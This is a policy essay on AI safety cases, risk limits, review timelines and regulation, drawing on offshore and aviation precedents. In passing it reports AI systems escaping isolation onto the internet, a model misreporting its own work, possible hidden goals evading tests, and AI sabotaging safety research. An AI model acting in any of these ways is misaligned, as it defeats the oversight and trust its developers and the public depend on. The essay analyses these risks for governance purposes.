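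The US aviation regulator also shows how a strong agency can lose control of the objective. It let Boeing's own staff do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. The limit of one in a billion was strict enough, but it did not apply to a malfunction of the aircraft's new flight-control software because Boeing had rated that malfunction as less than catastrophic. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

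Politicians could also misuse the power to block models. In June 2026, the Trump administration froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules, according to Axios. Amodei wants the power limited to the four dangers he names and protected against favouritism. A published objective would also help, because a company could use it to show that the government had treated it differently from a rival.

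David Sacks, who used to advise President Trump on AI, opposes the idea. He said on X that "a DMV for AI", a reference to the US offices that issue driving licences, would create long queues and handicap the United States against China (Fortune, 2026). Queues are a fair concern while so few people can evaluate a frontier model, but they are a clearer argument for a well-staffed regulator with deadlines than for letting developers choose their own limits.

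### Elected governments

Voters will bear most of the harm if a limit is too lenient, but they never chose the people who run AI companies or standards bodies. This is the best reason for a legislature to decide how many deaths or how large a loss counts as severe, and what chance of such harm people should have to tolerate. DeepMind's remark about the purview of society supports this conclusion.

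Australia may be the first test of who decides what counts as safe enough. On 10 November, after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website, the Australian government announced that it would legislate standards for frontier AI companies and create a regulator to enforce them, with technical help from the country's AI Safety Institute. The companies would have to allow independent evaluations and manage serious risks, but the government has not yet settled which companies the law will cover, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). It hasn't published a draft law, so we can't tell whether ministers will define acceptable risk or leave that to the developers.

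Most legislators lack the technical knowledge to write the tests themselves. Few could say whether a model that passed eleven tests of situational awareness was safe, so they would probably ask the developers. A legislature could instead set a limit on harm in plain terms and leave the tests to a technical body with its own staff and public money. Developers would still lobby over the limit, but they would have to do it in public, and the limit would be a number that journalists and voters could understand.

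### Is it too early to fix a standard?

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has long argued that companies should try out safety commitments before anyone treats them as settled. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), he proposed that companies promise specific safeguards if their models reach certain capabilities, and revise those promises as they learn. The case against fixing standards early is that researchers don't yet know which capabilities matter most or which safeguards work. If a legislature writes today's guesses into law, companies may spend years complying with the wrong tests.

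Amodei similarly thinks that laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have imposed pointless requirements and missed the most important risks, and that it was right to ask only for transparency then. He now considers the dangers clear enough for binding rules. Both men work for a company that such rules would constrain, although Amodei is asking for more regulation than the company currently faces.

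Part of his own proposal shows why Karnofsky is worried. According to Quartz (2026), it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, by developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed computing threshold could soon miss dangerous models. The revenue and spending thresholds would immediately exclude a dangerous model from a small company.

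These are good reasons not to make the tests permanent, but weaker reasons not to set a permanent limit on the harm people should have to tolerate, because that amount doesn't change when researchers find a better way to detect deception. A law could limit the chance of an event that kills 100 people and let a technical body replace the tests every few months. Hassabis suggests updating them quarterly.

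Waiting is also risky, because in the meantime developers set their own limits and can loosen them under pressure. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and scientific director of the safety nonprofit LawZero, said he understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary system. But Bengio wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory one, and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. A roadmap would need dates, because otherwise developers could say every year that the science was not ready.

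An early limit will probably be wrong, so the law should make it easy to correct. The limit could expire after a year unless the outside body renewed it, and only that body could loosen it before then. Developers could argue that a limit was too strict, and sometimes they would be right, but they would have to persuade the outside body before they released the model.

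## What happens when the people writing the case lack time, staff or evidence?

People who run short of time, staff or evidence usually finish the safety case anyway, with gaps that a careful reader can find. AI companies can fix many of these shortages by paying for more people and accepting delays, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic did more of both. But they don't yet have a method for showing that a very capable model isn't hiding its intentions, so a longer deadline alone won't produce a strong safety case for such a model.

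### What a producer needs

| Resource | What the producer does with it | How a shortage shows in the document |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | Follows up hazards and answers objections | Hazards left open, or marked for "further work" |
| People who know both the system and safety engineering | Work out how the whole system could cause harm | No threat model, or assumptions borrowed from other papers |
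| Computing power | Runs enough tests, of different kinds, on the current model | Many versions of one test, or results from an older model |
| Access to training decisions | Learns what training rewarded, and asks for changes | An argument that starts from a finished model |
| Methods that can support the claim | Gets from the test results to the conclusion | Evidence about an easier question than the one the claim raises |

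BAE's rushed work on the Nimrod left the first kind of gap. DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro contains some of the others. DeepMind supported its claim that severe harm requires situational awareness with "expert consensus", citing two sources. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found that those sources supported at most a weaker claim, that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. DeepMind also described three ways a model might do harm, by sabotaging code, research or decisions, but it didn't rate how likely or severe each was or argue that the list was complete.

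A reviewer can see gaps like these but usually can't see what caused them. DeepMind may have had plenty of staff and meant the paper as research. One of the reviewers' guesses was that DeepMind mainly wanted to present its tests, and that the claim of safety was secondary. Even a team with enough time may include evidence because it already has the results. Reviewers could ask the producers what they would have done with another month. A team that ran short of time will probably find that easier to answer than one that had enough.

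### Seven weeks in the lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into an index of capability. It found that between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead on this index changed hands after a median of about seven weeks. By comparison, the outside review of DeepMind's safety case took three months.

The review took 13 weeks partly because its six members each gave it only about one day a week, for a total of about 78 days of work. Six people working full time could do it in a little under three weeks if the work divided perfectly.

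Doubling the team from six people to 12 wouldn't halve the 13-day review, because some steps depend on others. The team had to settle what the case covered before it could model the system, and it needed a list of doubts before it could build counter-cases. If extra people couldn't speed up five of the 13 days, doubling the team would halve only the other eight, and the review would still take nine days.

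The 13 days also cover only one round of comments. If DeepMind had needed two weeks to reply and the reviewers had spent half as long on a second round, the total would have been about 30 working days, or six weeks. That is most of the seven weeks that a typical leader stays ahead, and it doesn't include the time needed to write the safety case.

At the end of the three months, the reviewers went back to their first notes and found a few significant doubts they had still not developed. One was that DeepMind had asked whether the model could scheme, but not how inclined it was to do so. Another was that DeepMind treated the ability to scheme as all or nothing, when a model might have part of it.

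Seven weeks is a measure of competitive pressure rather than a deadline, because a company can start its safety case months before a release and work on several models at once. But faster development shortens the useful life of a finished case. DeepMind expected its case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. METR has since estimated that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If a developer's pace doubled, a four-month safety case would have to cover as much progress as an eight-month one did before.

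### From rushed tests to longer delays

Press reports in 2024 described rushed safety testing of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that May. OpenAI reported in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside testers had access to versions of the model for several months before launch. These accounts could both be true, because testers can spend months on early versions while the company leaves very little time to test the final one, the version the public gets.

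In April 2025, reports said that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Automation speeds up existing tests, but somebody still has to think of the missing ones. OpenAI ran into this problem in 2026, when it let some staff use a model trained for very long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model failed in new ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and improved its monitoring before it restored limited access.

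Anthropic faced a similar choice in February 2025, when its safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. The company was about to release the model and was closing a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Dario Amodei allowed almost a week of extra tests, which showed the model was less capable than the staff had feared. He called the delay "painful", according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025).

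By late 2026 a week no longer looked like a long delay, as Anthropic had put off its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. OpenAI acknowledged that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". Outside testers have gained less time. SecureBio, for example, had only four business days with Astra.

Commercial pressure also persists. OpenAI had planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with another version about a month later. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newsletter writer Zvi thought the release cycle had become too fast and that the world could do without one version. The Standard's *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* reported in September, days after Amodei called for a slowdown, that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter Astra's success with businesses. One of the sources said that the company was evaluating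 the model's safety as part of the decision. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay and two more models seven weeks later. Those dates don't show how long its staff had for testing or whether anyone rushed.

### What safety work cost in 2026

OpenAI's new security standards took a lot of engineering work and caused "significant costs and delays" to its research, Help Net Security reported in August. Engineers isolated untrusted code more strictly, tightened network restrictions and removed shared services that an agent might exploit. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, said staff could not proceed with their work until it met the requirements, for "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. A rule like this encourages engineers to finish the safety work quickly, without the pressure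 to leave some of it out that a fixed deadline creates.

OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A company with a fixed amount of computing power for this work could therefore do about 17% less of it. The stricter rules also affected safety research, which needs access to the same models. OpenAI gave this research priority when it moved work to the secured systems. Otherwise, rules meant to make training safer could have delayed the evidence for the safety case.

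Anthropic gave up mainly staff and time. In August it said it had moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that by the end of November, dozens of engineers who had worked on making models more capable had moved to safety-related teams, and more than 100 other employees were doing the same. Some of these people may be among the 150. Anthropic had also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and started training sensitive models on isolated computers. Its smaller research projects continued, which should make up for some of the lost time.

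Outsiders can't check how long Anthropic delayed the training run. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the day the run begins. It accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already told investors in October about one of "more than a month", and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

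The delay didn't seem to worry shareholders. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day. The rise is weak evidence that a delay costs a company little money, because investors could expect Anthropic to sell its existing models in the meantime. Amodei considers six weeks substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants common standards so that more careful companies don't fall behind.

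### Greenblatt's argument about short timelines

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt argued that AI companies probably won't make strong safety cases in time for the most dangerous systems, by which he meant AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all remote work. He gave a company that builds such AI within four years less than a 20% chance of producing what he calls a high-assurance safety case. Such a case might, for example, have to show that the company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe over its lifetime is below 0.25%.

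He begins with security. A company can't claim that its model is safe if a hostile government could steal it, and he doubted that any company could keep out the most capable states within four years without severely reducing its productivity. The events of 2026 mostly support him. OpenAI twice failed to keep its models off the internet. The models escaped rather than being stolen, but a company whose controls can fail because of a mistake in its network settings is unlikely to be ready for a government's best hackers. Anthropic's 18,000 repairs suggest that companies can improve security by assigning more staff to it, and also that they had neglected a great deal.

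The company would then have to rule out scheming. Greenblatt gave about a 15% chance that all the evidence would look favourable, and even then he might put the chance of scheming at 3%. To reach 0.25%, the company would need monitoring and other controls that cut the risk by a factor of 12. He thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that even a tenfold cut would be infeasible at a price a competitive company could pay.

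OpenAI's tests caught GPT-6.1 Astra misreporting its own work, but they had missed the failures of the long-running model. METR was also unsure whether Claude Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. These cases support Greenblatt's narrower point that developers can't yet be confident that a model isn't scheming, though they don't show that any model was.

AI systems might do much of the missing safety research. Greenblatt estimated, on assumptions he considered optimistic, that they could add the equivalent of six years of work before the dangerous system arrived. But five of those years would come from AI that made researchers ten times as productive, and the company would first need to show that this AI wasn't sabotaging the research. METR thinks AI is a large part of the reason Anthropic is developing models faster, but its estimate concerns capabilities. If AI speeds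 up safety work by the same amount, the safety team can do no more work on each model than before.

Greenblatt also expected companies to proceed without a strong safety case. Waiting for one might take many years, which would ruin a company's position, and a careful company might believe that the world was safer if it kept competing. In 2026 the pauses lasted between 11 days and about six weeks, which fits his expectation that companies would spend little time on safety delays. He had allowed for an exception if someone caught a model clearly misbehaving, and OpenAI stopped training after its models escaped.

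Lastly, Greenblatt thought governments were unlikely to force companies to wait, and that the companies had shown little interest in coordinating. He was right about their attitude in 2025, but it has changed. OpenAI reversed its position in September 2026 and asked Congress for binding rules, as The Standard's *In shift, OpenAI calls for US rules on powerful AI* reports. Amodei now wants the law to block training models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. These are still proposals and would be difficult to pass in a divided Congress, so Greenblatt's conclusion still holds, even though one of his reasons for it is out of date.

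The systems Greenblatt had in mind are more capable than today's, so one year can't prove him right. A safety case that misses a 0.25% limit could still be useful. He thought a case for a 5% limit was more achievable, but doubted it would change a company's behaviour much more than an ordinary risk analysis would.

### Shortages that money can't fix

A company can pay for engineers, computing power and isolated systems, and it can gain time by giving up sales. Few people understand both frontier models and safety engineering, so finding them takes longer. For teams new to safety cases, DeepMind's reviewers recommend a workshop with an experienced specialist, then practice on a small safety case that another team has already assessed. The newcomers can then compare their results with that team's. A developer could train its own engineers in the same way.

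A larger budget will not quickly produce a test that nobody knows how to design. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI says AI safety cases are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because of the "emergent complexity" at each new level of capability. The company has also found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. The people writing safety cases may therefore have weaker evidence for more capable models, where it is most needed.

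Before a company delays a release, it should know whether more time would fix the gaps in its safety case. Suppose nobody has tested 40 of the software tools that the model can use, and nobody can tell whether the model behaves well only because it recognises the tests. Four more weeks might be enough to test the tools. Repeating the same tests of the model's behaviour for four weeks would leave the second question unanswered, and the extra pages of results might make the case look stronger than it is.

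The company could respond to the second gap by making a narrower claim or by relying on a different safeguard. During training, OpenAI relies on isolation. It says it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm, so it trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. This works only while the model can stay isolated. Once customers and staff use it for real work, the company has to rely more on alignment, and the missing evidence matters again.

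### Making better use of the time

The easiest remedy is to begin the safety case before training, while changing the design still takes little work. OpenAI now requires evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Amodei wants companies to assess risks before each new training run, before internal use and before release. Starting early doesn't remove the work at the end, because the finished model may behave differently from earlier versions.

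Producers could also reuse parts of an argument. Assurance 2.0, the method that DeepMind's reviewers followed, includes the idea of a library of standard arguments, each with the conditions under which it applies. An argument that a computing cluster has no route to the internet might carry over from one model to the next if testers attack the cluster again. An argument that the model is too weak to break out would not carry over, because the next model is meant to be stronger. Somebody would still need to check the conditions each time, or the producers would again be relying on borrowed assumptions.

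A protected budget would help with staff and computing power. Anthropic can move its engineers back to capabilities work at any time, and it will be most tempted to do so when a rival takes the lead. A company could decide before a training run how many people and how much computing power the safety case will get, and require the board's approval for any cut. The amount would be partly a guess, but managers would at least have to make any cut openly.

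A minimum review period would protect the time available for review. The 20 business days that the AEF-1 standard suggests would cover one full-time round of a review like that of DeepMind's case, but not a reply and a second round. Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to build the next one, which would also leave time for the reply and second round. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the model for safety work. Any such period should start when the reviewers have the documents they need, or a developer could use up most of it by providing them slowly.

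AI systems can do some of the work, such as rerunning tests after each update, keeping the list of hazards current and looking for claims that lack evidence. OpenAI already uses automated investigators to examine suspicious activity by its models. But while scheming is one of the risks in question, a developer shouldn't let a model write the argument for its own safety or that of a closely related model. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues' worry about text that nobody has understood also applies to AI-written drafts. A writer who accepts a fluent draft also loses the benefit that Joshua Clymer expects from struggling to write one.

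AI drafting would also make it very easy to write longer safety cases. If a team used AI to expand a 40-page case to 400 pages, a reviewer with four days would have to read 100 pages a day instead of ten. The reviewer would have less time to check each step, even if every added page were accurate.

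## What makes an adverse finding binding?

An adverse finding is binding if somebody outside the company can use it to stop a release. It is hardest to ignore where the law forbids an activity until a regulator has accepted the safety case, as British law has done for offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s. No AI developer in the European Union or the United States needs such permission to release a model, though the European Commission has been able to restrict or withdraw one since August 2026. The American state laws rely on published documents, audits and small fines.

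### From advice to permission

Honest audits in Gujarat probably reduced pollution mainly where plant owners expected the regulator to act on them. The possible consequences of an adverse finding run roughly from weak to strong:

| Consequence | What follows an adverse finding | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice | The reviewer tells the company | Release the model and say nothing |
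| Publication | Customers, journalists and legislators can read the finding | Release it and put up with the criticism |
| Duty to respond | The company must answer in writing by a deadline | Release it and explain why |
| Fine | An authority can make the company pay | Release it and perhaps pay later |
| Liability | People the model harms can sue, with the finding as evidence | Release it and hope that nobody gets hurt |
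| Prohibition | An authority can order the company to stop | Release it until the order arrives |
| Permissioning regime | The release can't start until a regulator accepts the safety case | Improve the case and apply again |

The order is only rough, since the threat of a ruinous lawsuit can influence a company more than a small fine. But liability works badly for the largest disasters, because a company worth $100 billion can't pay for $1 trillion of damage, so the last $900 billion gives it no financial reason to be careful. A critical review can also help people who sue the company by showing that it knew about the danger, which gives the company a reason not to commission one.

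A regulator can block a model under either a prohibition or a permissioning regime, but a model it hasn't ruled on can be released only under prohibition. If developers finish 20 models a year and the regulator has enough staff to examine six, the other 14 are released unexamined under prohibition but must wait under permissioning.

The burden of proof also differs. A regulator that wants to prohibit a release usually has to show that the model is dangerous, whereas a developer that needs permission has to show that the model is safe enough. A safety case already puts the burden on the developer, so it fits a permissioning regime better.

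### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, run by Occidental Petroleum. On 6 July 1988, a maintenance crew removed a safety valve from one of two pumps and covered the opening with a metal plate. That evening the other pump stopped. Most likely, the night shift, who didn't know the valve was missing, then started the pump that lacked it, and gas condensate leaked past the plate and exploded. About 20 minutes later, a gas pipeline from a neighbouring platform burst in the fire. Of the 226 people on board, 165 died, many while waiting in the accommodation block for instructions. Two rescuers also died, bringing the total to 167.

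Occidental's managers had already received a private report warning that a long fire fed by the gas pipelines could destroy the platform, but they thought such a fire too unlikely to act on.

Lord Cullen led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster and reported in November 1990. Government inspectors had visited the oil platform in the weeks before the disaster, and he found their inspections too superficial to be much of a test of safety. The inspectors worked for the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil and gas production. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations. In 1991 it moved offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which had no responsibility for production.

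The regulations that followed in 1992 required every operator to send the HSE a safety case showing that it had identified the hazards that could cause a major accident and was controlling them. Existing platforms had until November 1995, after which nobody could run one unless the HSE had accepted its case. Later versions of the regulations kept this rule.

An operator can't legally produce oil without an accepted safety case, however much it is willing to pay. The pressure to start production, which might otherwise lead a company to ignore its reviewers, therefore gives it a reason to answer their objections quickly.

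### What the offshore rules achieved

No British platform has had a disaster on that scale since, and companies reported fewer serious leaks of oil and gas over the following decades. It is hard to say how much of this the safety cases caused. In 1989, before the safety cases existed, the government had ordered operators to fit emergency shutdown valves to their pipelines, which dealt with one of the worst features of the fire. New rules on fire and evacuation took effect in the same years as the safety cases. Piper Alpha had also frightened managers, who would probably have spent more on safety under any rules.

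The lack of another disaster is weak evidence that the new regime works, because such disasters were already rare. If they happened once every 20 years on average and the new regime had no effect, there would still be about a 21% chance of seeing none in the 31 years since November 1995.

Accepting a safety case also didn't guarantee that operators would follow it. HSE inspectors examined nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007 and found that many operators were not maintaining safety-critical equipment properly. The offshore regime shows that a regulator can make a whole industry wait for acceptance without shutting it down, but it gives much less reliable evidence about how many lives this saved.

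### The European Union

The EU's powers over general-purpose AI are the strongest now in force. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can request documents and information from a developer. Under *Article 92*, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through a programming interface or to the source code. Under *Article 93*, it can request that the developer reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*, this last power took effect on 2 August 2026.

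The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the AI Act's rules on these models or refuses its request for information, access or a measure. The fine can be up to 3% of the developer's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

None of this has to happen before a release. The Commission's AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting a measure, and the model can stay on sale while they talk. The power to restrict or withdraw a model applies only to the European market, so it can't stop a company from training a model in California or using it there.

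The Code of Practice adds an outside review. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers that sign the code must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, and must give them access that includes the model's written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. Developers are exempt if the model is comparably safe to one that has already proved safe, or if they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Since so few organisations can do this work, the second exemption could apply quite often.

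CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary. Under the Code, an evaluator who finds a serious problem cannot hold back the model, because the developer decides by its own criteria whether the risk is acceptable.

### The American states

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't begin until a year later (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, 2026). They will apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

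Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the yearly review as a compliance audit. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had followed its framework without deciding whether any particular model was safe. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer and must have access to all the material it needs. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy and send the report to a state agency and the attorney general, according to Cooley (2026).

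The audit thus serves mainly to publish information, and the fines behind it are modest. Carahsoft (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and members of the public cannot sue under it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on the same day as the Illinois law, has similar duties to publish a framework and report serious incidents, but does not require an audit. California already had a similar law, SB 53, and added two more laws in September 2026. SB 813 requires the state, by January 2028, to certify organisations that can test frontier models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The two laws should make it easier to find a reputable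 reviewer, but neither report describes any power to refuse a release.

NPR reported in the autumn that no law required outside evaluations of AI models. Illinois is only a partial exception, since its audits are more than a year away and will check compliance with a policy rather than test a model.

### The federal bill and the White House Accord

The strongest American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would require the largest developers to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce. The organisation would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, including for models used only internally.

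The bill sets out in detail how a developer must respond to a verifier's report. The verifier would send its report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes first. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it would do about any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether that was enough. The government would receive the developer's full response, including the verifier's opinion, within 30 days of the original report. A verifier that missed a serious failure could lose its licence, but one that reported the failure and recommended an adequate remedy could keep its licence if the developer ignored the recommendation. This gives verifiers a good reason to put their objections in writing.

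A verifier that concluded a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary could renew the final order only after a new finding of danger.

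The bill's emergency orders are prohibitions rather than part of a permissioning regime, and many adverse findings would not trigger one. A finding like METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey might lead to corrective action under the bill, but it could not justify an emergency order, because the Secretary would have to show that the danger existed.

The bill has not passed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking it in November and might proceed without Obernolte. A new Congress begins in January, so supporters will have to reintroduce the bill. Democrats will then control both houses, but President Trump could still veto it.

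Trump's own approach, the White House Accord, is voluntary. It asks each of the six companies that signed it in September for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The committee is supposed to make sure that the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify how to test a model. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's leaders and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

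| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who checks | Can anyone outside the company refuse a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | The Commission or experts it appoints | Not in advance, but the Commission can request a restriction or withdrawal |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Outside evaluators, with two exceptions | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | In effect from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | An auditor the developer hires | No |
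| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed, with certification due by January 2028 | Certified verifiers and registered auditors | No such power reported |
| New York RAISE Act | In effect from January 2027 | No required auditor | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Auditors and licensed verifiers | The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model in an emergency |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | An auditor or evaluator working with each company | No |

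Governments can sometimes stop a model by other means, such as the export-control order on Anthropic's models in June. But that order did not require a reviewer's finding about a safety case, and no such finding could have been relied on to lift it.

### When a fine costs less than a delay

A company deciding whether to obey a reviewer may compare the cost of waiting with the cost of getting caught. Suppose its yearly turnover is $50 billion. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would be $1.5 billion. If the company thinks it has a 25% chance of being fined the maximum, the expected cost is $375 million.

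Suppose also that the reviewer has found a problem that would take a month to fix, in a model that will earn a tenth of the company's revenue, or $5 billion a year. A month's delay would then cost about $417 million in sales. On these invented figures, ignoring the reviewer would cost about $42 million less than waiting. The chance of a fine would have to exceed about 28% for waiting to cost less.

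A longer repair makes the fine even less effective. If the repair takes more than about three and a half months, the lost sales exceed $1.5 billion, so the developer would save money by releasing the model even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine. The developer might also not have to pay the fine until years later.

The comparison overstates the cost of waiting, because some customers will buy the model a month later. If the developer permanently loses only half of the $417 million, a 14% chance of the maximum fine is enough to make waiting cheaper. A fine would also damage the company's reputation, and some executives would obey the law even if breaking it were more profitable.

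A restriction creates a different incentive from a fine because the developer loses sales until it fixes the problem, whereas it can pay a fine and leave the problem in place. If Europe provides a fifth of the model's sales, withdrawing it there costs about $83 million a month. The loss is small at first, but it reaches $500 million after six months and equals the maximum fine after 18. Meanwhile, the company can't sell the model to Europeans, which matters more than the money if the model is dangerous.

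The restriction still depends partly on the fine, since a developer that defied the Commission's request would again face one of up to 3%. But open defiance is much easier to prove than a weak safety argument, so the chance of a fine should be well above 25%. Large European customers might also stop using a model that the Commission had told its developer to withdraw.

The American penalties are small compared with these sums. In Illinois, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which the same developer takes in about every ten minutes. Breaking an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, but the model in this example earns nearly $14 million a day, so the fine for a single violation might not be enough on its own to stop the company. The bill would also make wilful violations a crime, which executives would probably take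 more seriously.

### The case against binding power

A regulator can't make good use of a power to stop models if it doesn't understand them. Buhl and colleagues list limited capacity to review safety cases as one of three main obstacles to using them for decisions. Reviewers need computing power as well as expertise. The Next Web reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. A regulator that needed the developer's own credits to examine its models would find it awkward to reject them. Europe has appointed 60 independent experts, but it will also need the staff and computers to test their suspicions.

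Weak expertise does more harm in one respect in a permissioning regime than in a voluntary one, because when a regulator accepts a bad safety case, the developer can cite that approval to answer every later critic. The Ministry of Defence's acceptance of the Nimrod safety case similarly gave the RAF false confidence.

Regulators can also start to serve the industry they oversee, which is known as capture. Cullen's remedy was to separate safety from the promotion of production. The FRONTIER Act would do nearly the opposite, because it would give the emergency power to the secretary of the department responsible for promoting American business. The Secretary would have to consult the bill's new Under Secretary for AI Security, but could overrule that official.

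The Commerce Department's recent record is not reassuring. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating a major Nvidia customer for suspected chip smuggling, and that the case went to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure.

The bill tries to prevent misuse of the power. A developer could get a quick hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, then appeal to the courts, and Congress would see every order. These are good protections against stopping a safe model. But the summary from Trahan's office describes no duty for the Secretary to explain ignoring a verifier's warning, although a captured regulator would be more likely to ignore a warning than to stop a safe model.

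Delay is a harder problem for AI than it was offshore. A platform may operate for 30 years, so its owner can tolerate a review that takes several months, but the leading AI model typically keeps its lead for about seven weeks. Developers have resisted even voluntary reviews that were much weaker. A draft executive order in May 2026 proposed giving the government 90 days to look at new models, but after industry objections the signed version allowed 30, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

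Oil companies also couldn't move their North Sea fields to another country, whereas an AI developer can train a model abroad or keep it out of Europe. The EU limits the first option by regulating what companies sell in Europe, wherever they are based. A company could avoid the rules by leaving the European market, but it would lose the same sales as in a withdrawal.

The most serious objection is that companies will hide evidence that could block a release. An engineer who suspects a problem might not run the test, or a manager might ask staff to discuss it only by phone. A developer that expects an auditor to enforce its framework also has a reason to write a vague one. The FRONTIER Act would set minimum requirements for frameworks, let verifiers see unredacted records and interview staff, and require verifiers to report any limits on their access. Verifiers would still have no results to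 review if a company never ran the test.

These objections apply more strongly to requiring permission for every release than to giving a regulator the power to stop one. A regulator with only ten good engineers would create a long queue if it had to approve every update, but it might handle two emergencies a year competently. If it only stepped in for emergencies, it would depend on somebody telling it which models to examine.

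### Staff who report problems

Employees often know about a problem before auditors do. Cullen's inquiry heard that offshore workers were reluctant to complain about safety because they feared for their jobs. In 1992, the year of the safety case regulations, Parliament passed a separate law to protect offshore safety representatives from dismissal and other punishment.

Protection could make a large difference even if each employee remains unlikely to speak up. Suppose that ten people know about a concealed test result and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 40%. If protection raises each person's chance to 15%, the chance of at least one report rises to 80%. In reality, people in the same team influence each other, so one visible dismissal might silence all ten.

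Illinois' law creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise concerns about AI safety, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the law's internal reporting duties among the features that go beyond California's and New York's laws. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive covers people who report breaches of the AI Act.

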